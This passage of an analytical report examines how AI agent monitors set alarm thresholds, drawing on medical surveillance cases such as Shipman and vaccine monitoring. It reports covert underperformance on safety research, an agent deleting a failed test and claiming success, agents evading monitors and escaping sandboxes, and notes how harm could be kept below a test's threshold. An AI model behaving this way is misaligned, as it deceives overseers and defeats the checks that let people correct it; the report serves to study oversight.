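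The closest thing to a measured detection rate is a comparison with employee reports. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, and found others that they had not. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were 30, for example, the miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. The comparison also covers only what employees noticed, and harm that looks ordinary at every step is hard for both people and monitors to notice.

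*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found much higher rates of misbehaviour in 8,600 real coding sessions. Around 2% of the sessions contained a severe case of evading a monitor, and around 2% contained a severe case of overstating success. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. At these rates, ten million runs would contain about 200,000 severe cases of each behaviour.

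OpenAI's monitor didn't necessarily miss nearly all of them, because the agents and users differ, and an agent that exaggerates its success may not meet OpenAI's standard for a moderate alert. The comparison does show how strongly an alert rate depends on what the developer counts as worth an alert.

### Stopping single actions

Anthropic also checks actions before its agents carry them out. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. That month, the screening blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions.

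That is at least 21,000 blocks a month, or nearly 700 a day. Blocks can be far more common than alarms that need a reviewer, because a block doesn't have to involve one. Each block also applies to one decision rather than a whole run. If runs had 100 decisions each and blocks were independent, about 0.2% of runs would contain at least one block, which is twice the example's limit for false alarms.

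Screening of this kind works much like the maximum rule, since a single bad action is enough to trigger it. The cybersecurity researcher Chetan Arora told The Indian Express that current monitoring is particularly likely to miss slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic enough to raise an alarm. Arora's example is an OpenAI agent that was collecting public data on medical spending and tried another route when the Australian Medicare website denied it access. Arora argues that a retry after a refusal should count as a warning sign. A monitor could count these retries over a whole run, even though each request may look routine on its own.

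Even a good score can fail to lead to an alarm. According to The Indian Express, the research organisation METR identified several ways a monitor of single actions can fail: the action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor or evade detection, or a reviewer may wrongly clear the alarm. If a harmful action had a 90% chance of avoiding each of these four failures, the overall detection rate would be only 66%.

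Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish figures on how well they oversee their agents. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* lists the proposed measures as the share of activity monitored, the time until review and how often agents' behaviour is flagged. These figures would help outsiders estimate the review workload but would not give them a detection rate.

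### Why most alarms concern authorised work

Calculating precision requires people to investigate the alarms. Snowflake, a cloud data company, investigated 610 sessions that its misuse detector had flagged in internal data.

| Reviewers' conclusion | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

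The precision is therefore 3.4%, or 8.0% if all 28 unresolved cases turn out to be real. Reviewers investigated about 29 sessions for each confirmed detection. Snowflake warns against treating the results as production accuracy, since the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard. The results also omit the total number of sessions, so they don't give a false-positive rate.

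Most of the false alarms came from tasks such as defensive security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks, which involve many of the same commands as an attack. Suppose that authorised staff run 27 network scans for every malicious one, and that the detector scores only the technique. Both kinds of scan then get the same score, so any threshold that catches the malicious scan also flags the other 27. Precision is therefore 1 in 28, or 3.6%.

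A better aggregation rule wouldn't solve this. An authorised penetration test, in which staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses, produces suspicious steps for hours. A cumulative sum would cross its threshold with near certainty, and a longer test would add to the apparent evidence. The test differs from a real attack in who asked for the work and whether they had permission, which can't be determined from the commands. Snowflake likewise found that the model's confidence was a poor substitute for context.

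Snowflake describes a two-stage monitoring system. A cheap model screens every run, and a stronger one reassesses the flagged runs using information such as the user's role and the authorised scope of the work. In a three-week trial on about 6,000 sessions from staff who test security, the first stage flagged potentially risky activity by every participant, but no alerts remained after the second stage.

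If the sessions were independent, zero alerts in 6,000 would put the false-positive rate below 0.05%. But they came from one group doing similar work, so the evidence for that bound is weaker. Snowflake also reports no real misuse in this group, so the trial tested only false alarms. The same context might help a malicious insider with the same role and permissions avoid an alert.

A second trial covered about 12,000 runs by engineers. The detector flagged three engineers, and one case was real: an agent had terminated a process for every user of a shared cloud workspace. The other two engineers were doing software development that resembled mapping a network. Three models also independently reviewed every run, including those the detector had not flagged, and people examined the cases on which the models disagreed. This check can find some harm that the detector missed, but not harm that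 all three models overlook.

In production, the detector handles about 18,000 runs a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or fewer than 36. Investigating 36 runs at half an hour each would take 18 hours, more than two full-time reviewers can work in a day.

### Poor work that shows only in totals

Snowflake's reviewers could settle most cases by reading one session carefully. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without telling the user, a problem that one session may not reveal.

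According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI first noticed GPT-6 Astra's abnormal behaviour on 20 August. Researchers had seen the model add unnecessary prerequisites, abandon working solutions and report obstacles that didn't exist. One project made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

OpenAI tested this with pairs of coding tasks. The code in each pair was technically identical, but the names, comments and documentation presented one task as safety research and the other as research on making models more capable. OpenAI used a hidden checklist to measure how much of the work the model completed. Astra completed about 10% of the items under the safety framing and 16% under the capabilities framing, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap.

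| Runs left out of the comparison | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Explicit refusals | 5 |
| Also those whose reasoning contained a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also those whose reasoning contained even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Most of the gap therefore came from runs in which the model neither refused nor wrote down a decision to do less. The last row links the gap to ethical doubt, but doubt may not be the cause, because the runs with doubts may also differ in other ways. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation and found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research.

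In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that its monitors did not flag most of the sessions in which researchers had noticed the model covertly underperforming. In everyday use, the model's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help silently in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. OpenAI says the 0.25% figure may be a lower bound, because an experiment found underperformance without any such decision.

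A missed item is weak evidence of underperformance because the model misses 84% of items even under the capabilities framing. In a sequential probability ratio test of a 10% completion rate against a normal rate of 16%, the log-likelihood ratios are

- log(0.90/0.84) = 0.069 for a missed item;
- log(0.10/0.16) = −0.470 for a completed one.

One completed item thus cancels almost seven missed ones. Even a model that completed nothing would have to miss 99 items in a row to reach the alarm boundary of 6.80, which corresponds to a 0.1% false-positive rate and 90% detection. An underperforming model adds only

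0.9 × 0.069 − 0.1 × 0.470 ≈ 0.015

per item on average. If items are independent, the test takes about 390 items on average to reach a decision on such a model. A test with a fixed number of items and the same error rates needs about 640.

In practice, items from one task are correlated because they share the same code and the same run, and a wrong turn or a decision to do less can affect all of them. If each task has ten items and any two of them have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the total is 3.7 times as large as under independence (1 + 9 × 0.3). The fixed test would then need about 2,400 items, or 240 tasks instead of 64.

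The normal completion rate also has to be accurate. If slightly harder tasks lowered it from 16% to 13%, the sequential test's false alarm rate for a model doing its best would rise from 0.1% to about 20%. In everyday use, safety tasks and capabilities tasks differ in many ways, so a lower completion rate on safety tasks could just mean that they are harder. OpenAI's matched pairs rule out this explanation because only the framing differs within each pair.

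Such a comparison needs even more data, because the developer has to estimate both rates. With independent items and the same error limits, a fixed test needs about 1,200 items under each framing. Comparing each item with its exact counterpart could reduce that number, because some of the variation in difficulty cancels out.

Everyday work has no hidden list of items either, so a monitor in production would have had nothing to add up. An operator could run a fixed set of matched tasks at regular intervals, but a capable model might recognise them as a test. The researcher whose project sped up after a change of model had informally made this kind of comparison on real work.

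### What developers disclose about their alarms

None of these three companies appears to have published the threshold at which its agent monitor raises an alarm, or a formula for combining evidence from many steps or runs. OpenAI has described severity levels, and Anthropic has given a rate of blocked decisions. The closest published rule is the moving average of token scores in Anthropic's safeguards against weapons misuse, but it applies to single exchanges.

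Snowflake splits long sessions into overlapping sections and combines the findings into one result, but doesn't specify how. If one flagged section is enough to flag a session, long sessions will raise more false alarms than short ones.

Without knowing the thresholds and the distribution of benign scores, outsiders can't work out how a stricter or looser alarm would change the number of runs flagged. They also can't tell whether weak evidence from many runs ever leads to an alarm.

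### How far developers rely on monitors

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, describe AI monitors as the main oversight of agents that developers use internally. They propose that independent evaluators work inside these companies and test claims such as whether monitors cover every internal use and would detect a rogue agent. Monitoring also has a public role. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, calls it a key part of OpenAI's effort to reassure regulators and legislators.

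In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, Anthropic's interpretability team says it is concerned that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as models do more of their thinking internally, so it is working on monitors that inspect activations. Anthropic already runs such monitors in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

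A day earlier, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). It reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than expected. In one experiment, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (environments that restrict what an agent can do) while a monitor checked only their actions.

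凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the results for the weakest sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Because it refused in 64% of all episodes, these escapes made up about 16% of the total. The test used a pre-release version without its usual safeguards.

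The attempts behind the 45% include failed ones, so it isn't the monitor's miss rate, which would leave out attempts that did no harm. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions, which suggests it works better when harm takes many conspicuous steps than when it takes a few ordinary ones.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra similarly acknowledges that models of this class could evade monitors of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly on tasks that need little reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi interprets the next version's system card as showing that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they see both the reasoning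 and the actions.

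## Case records: sequential alarms for slow harm in medicine

Doctors and regulators have run sequential tests on deaths and side effects since the 2000s. Researchers have also replayed the tests on older cases where inquiries later established how much harm had occurred. Investigators had time to follow up only a limited number of alarms. The records also show what happened after an alarm, which experiments on AI agents rarely do.

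### Harold Shipman

Harold Shipman was an English family doctor who murdered patients, mostly older women, for more than two decades until police arrested him in 1998. A public inquiry identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) to Shipman's patients aged 65 and over, using records from 1979 to 1997.

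A count of deaths means little without an expected count, because doctors with frail patients see more of them die. *Risk adjustment* gives each patient a probability of dying, based on facts such as age, and adds these up to get the expected number of deaths, *E*. Suppose that *O* patients actually die and the test looks for a doubling of the death rate. Under a Poisson model, the standard one for counts of rare events, the log-likelihood ratio is

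*O* log 2 − *E*.

Each death adds 0.69 to the sum, and each expected death subtracts 1. If the death rate has doubled, the sum gains 0.386 per expected death on average. It reaches 6.80, the boundary for a 0.1% false-positive rate and 90% detection, after about 18 expected deaths, when about 18 extra patients have died. If the rate is only 1.5 times the expected one, the same test takes about 171 expected deaths, and about 86 extra patients have died by then. The sum tends to fall if the rate is below 1.44 times the expected one.

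Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that, with boundaries they considered reasonable, the alarm for Shipman would have come in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) puts the earlier alarm at the end of 1985, just before the 65th confirmed murder. Another 151 confirmed victims died after that date. Ritchie, reviewing a later book by Spiegelhalter, gives the date as 1984 and the number of lives saved as 175.

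These figures assume that someone would have acted on the alarm at once and discovered the murders. They also assume that death rates for individual GPs were available. Spiegelhalter and Best stress that in practice they never were, and that researchers could later reconstruct them only from 1993 onward.

### Heart surgery at Bristol

Spiegelhalter and colleagues also ran the test on deaths among babies under one year old who had heart surgery at Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1984 and 1995. It would have raised an alarm after the publication of the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register, up to four years before the data end. Because the alarm depended on that publication, the case suggests that the obstacle was again the comparison rate, since a hospital can't tell from its own deaths alone whether its results are unusually bad.

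The third dataset covered a team of adult heart surgeons in London, whose results did not differ significantly from those expected. But one uneventful series provides little information about false alarms, because measuring how often they occur requires data on many doctors who have done nothing wrong.

### A thousand other doctors

The Shipman Inquiry commissioned such a study from Paul Aylin and colleagues at Imperial College London. In *Following Shipman* (2003), they ran cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts on annual deaths among the patients of 1,009 GPs in five English health authorities from 1993 to 1999. Even after they adjusted for patients' ages, death rates varied more than 30-fold between GPs. The data contained little else about patients' health, so the researchers widened the range of variation they treated as normal.

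Plus Magazine's *Could maths have caught Shipman* describes a method that converts each GP's annual death rate into a score that should follow a standard normal distribution when nothing is wrong. Shipman's roughly ten extra deaths a year in the early 1990s shifted the mean of this score to 1.7, and nearly 40 extra deaths in 1998 shifted it to 6.6.

| Shift the chart was designed for | GPs flagged, including Shipman | Expected yearly change in the sum at a shift of 1.7 |
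|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 33 | +1.4 |
| 4 standard deviations | 12 | −1.2 |

The last column uses the usual formula for a CUSUM's log-likelihood ratios. The chart that flagged fewer innocent doctors would have tended to fall back to zero while Shipman was killing about ten people a year. According to an estimate in a witness statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry, which examined baby deaths at an English hospital, this chart would have flagged Shipman about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. The signal alone would not have shown that he was a murderer, according to the same statement.

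Investigators had to find out why the other 11 doctors had crossed the threshold. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) examined the five who worked in West Sussex. Their patients' death rates were 1.45 to 2.39 times the local average after adjustment for age and sex. Two experienced GPs read the notes of 153 dead patients and found no evidence of poor care. The rates were probably high because these doctors looked after many nursing-home residents. About 37% of their patients' deaths occurred in nursing homes or private hospitals, compared with 22% in West Sussex as a whole.

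Snowflake found something similar when authorised security work set off its misuse detector. The score was accurate, but the baseline did not account for an innocent reason for it. The review also relied on notes that were often incomplete, and in 39 of the 153 cases neither reviewer would have issued a death certificate based on them. Billett and colleagues point out that attributing deaths to nursing homes does not establish how many deaths would occur there with good care. They describe the investigation as time-consuming and costly.

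If the 4-standard-deviation chart flagged the same share of all 27,000 GPs in England and Wales, about 320 would need investigating. At West Sussex's average of 31 sets of notes per doctor, reviewers would have to read nearly 10,000 sets. The study's precision of 1 in 12 is also higher than it would be nationally, because the study included Shipman. If there were one such murderer among all 27,000 GPs, precision would be about 1 in 320.

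### What a larger group does to the threshold

Ordinary alarm thresholds limit the false alarms for one doctor over time. If a regulator applied a 5% limit separately to each of 27,000 doctors, it would allow about 1,350 false alarms. To keep the chance of even one false alarm among them at 5%, the regulator can divide the 5% by the number of doctors. The table shows how much this delays an alarm in a one-sided test for a shift of 2, if a doctor's patients die as often as Shipman's did in the early 1990s. The figures are rough because they ignore overshoot.

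| Doctors monitored | Limit for each doctor | Threshold on the log scale | Years to the alarm | Extra deaths by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.0 | 2 | 21 |
| 1,009 | 0.005% | 9.9 | 7 | 71 |
| 27,000 | 0.0002% | 13.2 | 9 | 94 |

Most of the increase comes from the first thousand doctors, because the threshold grows with the logarithm of their number. The Imperial team was less strict. According to Spiegelhalter and Best, it chose thresholds by estimating the share of harmful doctors the charts would catch and the share of alarms that would be false. Spiegelhalter and Best consider such monitoring feasible with good data, but only as a screening tool that starts a cautious, multi-stage investigation.

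### Vaccines and the maximised SPRT

Timing is simpler in vaccine surveillance because any risk from a new vaccine is present from the first dose, so the test doesn't have to search for an unknown starting point. Speed still matters, as *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) shows with the rotavirus vaccine Rotashield, which reached US infants in late 1998. The vaccine raised the risk of a bowel obstruction more than 20-fold in the period 3 to 14 days after vaccination, and over 500,000 infants had received at least one dose before the manufacturer withdrew it.

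The US Vaccine Safety Datalink links vaccination and medical records for over nine million members of health plans. In 2005 it began routine weekly monitoring of new vaccines. Each plan sends only a few numbers, such as how many people received the vaccine and how many had a given outcome. Researchers then compare the observed number of cases with the expected number.

They started with Wald's SPRT, but the result depended on the size of risk they tested for. For one new childhood vaccine, testing for a 20% increase and testing for a doubling led to opposite conclusions. The same problem arises with a CUSUM designed for the wrong shift. If the true risk is 1.2 times normal, the log-likelihood ratio in a test for a doubling falls by an average of 0.17 per expected case, so they would probably declare the vaccine safe. In a test for a 20% increase, it rises by an average of 0.02, so the test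 will probably raise an alarm eventually.

The statistician Martin Kulldorff solved this with the *maximised SPRT* (maxSPRT), a generalised likelihood ratio test that uses whichever increase in risk best fits the data. For Poisson counts with more cases than expected, the statistic is

*O* log(*O*/*E*) − (*O* − *E*),

and otherwise it is zero. If 5 seizures are expected and 12 occur, it equals 3.5. The user chooses the permitted probability of a false alarm and a maximum length of surveillance. The maximum is necessary because this statistic would eventually cross any fixed threshold by chance if monitoring never ended.

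The maxSPRT became the standard method in the Datalink. Leite (2018) found 31 near real-time vaccine surveillance systems, mostly in the US. The Poisson version of the maxSPRT was the most common test, at 44%, followed by the binomial version at 24%.

One correct alarm concerned MMRV, a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox that regulators licensed in 2005. Weekly monitoring showed more seizures 7 to 10 days after vaccination. Researchers already knew that the older MMR vaccine could cause seizures, so they compared children who received MMRV with those who received separate MMR and chickenpox vaccines. The seizure risk was 1.98 times as high with MMRV (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73). After further analyses confirmed the result, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended separate vaccines for the first dose in young children, unless parents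 preferred the combination.

When the researchers tried the system on historical data, the newer, acellular whooping-cough vaccine falsely appeared to cause more seizures than the older whole-cell vaccine, although earlier trials had suggested the opposite. Davis attributes this to a rise in recorded seizures over time, most likely because the health plans had become better at collecting data. The newer vaccine was used later, so it appeared more dangerous. Once the researchers controlled for the trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk. Collecting more data would have strengthened the false result, because the original comparison ignored the trend.

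Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011) report that the Datalink prevented some causes of false signals, but others are unavoidable in any such system. Investigators check whether cases cluster at a plausible time after vaccination, look for other differences between the groups, and read medical charts. The review *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* recommends following rapid monitoring with a large cohort study, because early samples are usually too small to control for such differences.

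A monitor that raises no alarm can also be useful, within limits. When doctors reported a few cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, after a new meningococcal vaccine, the Datalink showed no increase in cases and vaccination continued. But few people had been vaccinated by then, so a firm answer required a much larger study.

### Hospital mortality alerts

England has monitored hospital deaths with CUSUMs since 2007. Imperial College runs a separate chart for each of 122 diagnoses and procedures at each hospital trust, and sets the thresholds so that each chart has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year. A statistical model uses age, sex, other illnesses, deprivation, emergency admission and several other factors to predict each patient's risk of death.

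*Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) estimates how many alarms chance alone would produce. The system has 16,470 charts, one for each of 122 groups at each of 135 trusts, so a 0.1% yearly false alarm rate per chart gives up to 17 false alarms a year. Over the study period of nearly three years, chance could account for 49 of the 255 alerts, or 19%. This estimate excludes false alarms caused by errors in the records or the risk model.

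A second study, *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018), followed 204 alerts from 2011 to 2013. The national regulator pursued 154 of them and asked the trusts to investigate. In the table, one alert can have several findings.

| Finding in pursued alerts | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Care that could be improved | 106 | 69% |
| Errors in how staff recorded diagnoses or treatment | 77 | 50% |
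| Failings that may have affected patients' outcomes | 38 | 25% |

The 69% is weak evidence that the alerts found unusually bad hospitals. The median review covered 24 patients, and a careful reader of 24 records might find something to improve at almost any hospital. The study had no comparison group of hospitals without alerts. The 25% is closer to a measure of real harm, but it relies on trusts judging their own failings. If none of the 50 alerts that the regulator closed involved such failings, the share falls to 19%.

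Trusts found problems with care in 75% of single alerts, but in only 52% of cases with two or more alerts for the same condition within a year. One possible reason is that a lasting error in the expected rate keeps triggering alarms, just as a lasting decline in care would.

Some alerts mattered a great deal. One helped to trigger the first investigation of Stafford Hospital, which exposed severe failings in emergency care.

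The process was slow. The median time from crossing the threshold to the letter informing the trust was 15 weeks, and the regulator then kept the case open for a median of 23 weeks. Together that is about nine months, not counting the time the evidence took to build up. In the 12 months before an alert, the average affected group had about 12 more deaths than expected, though part of this excess is chance, because alerts follow periods with unusually many deaths.

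That selection also makes it hard to tell whether alerts save lives. The relative risk of death fell by 61% in the nine months after an alert. But the average number of deaths had already dropped from 3.8 to 2.5 a month in the first three months, when most trusts had not yet received a letter. Some hospitals may have noticed the problem themselves. Mortality would also fall after a run of bad luck, even if care did not change.

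A newer system for maternity units is designed for a much faster response. It tracks stillbirths and deaths within 28 days among babies born at term, using a CUSUM set to detect a doubling of the national rate. NHS England's *Annex 5* requires a unit to complete a safety check within eight working days of a signal. The reference rate uses three years of national data, so a single unit can hardly shift its own baseline, although a nationwide decline could.

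The faster response brings far more frequent alarms. NHS England's *Annex 4* sets average run lengths of 20 and 100 for its two alarm levels, and describes these as false-positive rates of 5% and 1%. If each step is a month, a unit with an ordinary death rate has roughly a 45% chance of a lower-level alarm within a year and an 11% chance of a higher-level one. That many false alarms may be acceptable if each prompts a short internal check, which NHS England compares to responding to a smoke alarm, but it would be far too many if each prompted a police investigation.

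### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

The medical results apply most directly to agent harms that operators can count, because deaths are easy to count and large populations provide an expected rate. A hospital with twice the expected deaths has a problem with its care, its patients' risk estimates or its records, unless the excess is due to chance. Suspicion scores are harder to interpret because each is a noisy estimate for one step, and an agent may score twice the usual level only because it received an unusual task.

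The unit of monitoring also differs. Shipman worked for decades, but an agent's run may end after 100 steps, so a closer counterpart to a doctor is a model version or customer account that operators follow across many runs. Either can produce more scores in a day than a GP's practice produces deaths in a century. Evidence of persistent harm could therefore build up much sooner, but so could the effect of any error in the baseline.

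Finally, nobody was tracking Shipman's death rate, so the case can't show how he would have responded to monitoring. A murderer who knew about a test for a doubled death rate could have kept deaths below 1.44 times the expected number, so that the sum would tend to decrease. Shipman could write a false cause on a death certificate, but the death still counted toward the total. An agent that recognises a monitor may be able to change the evidence by wording its reasoning and actions so that each step gets a lower suspicion score.
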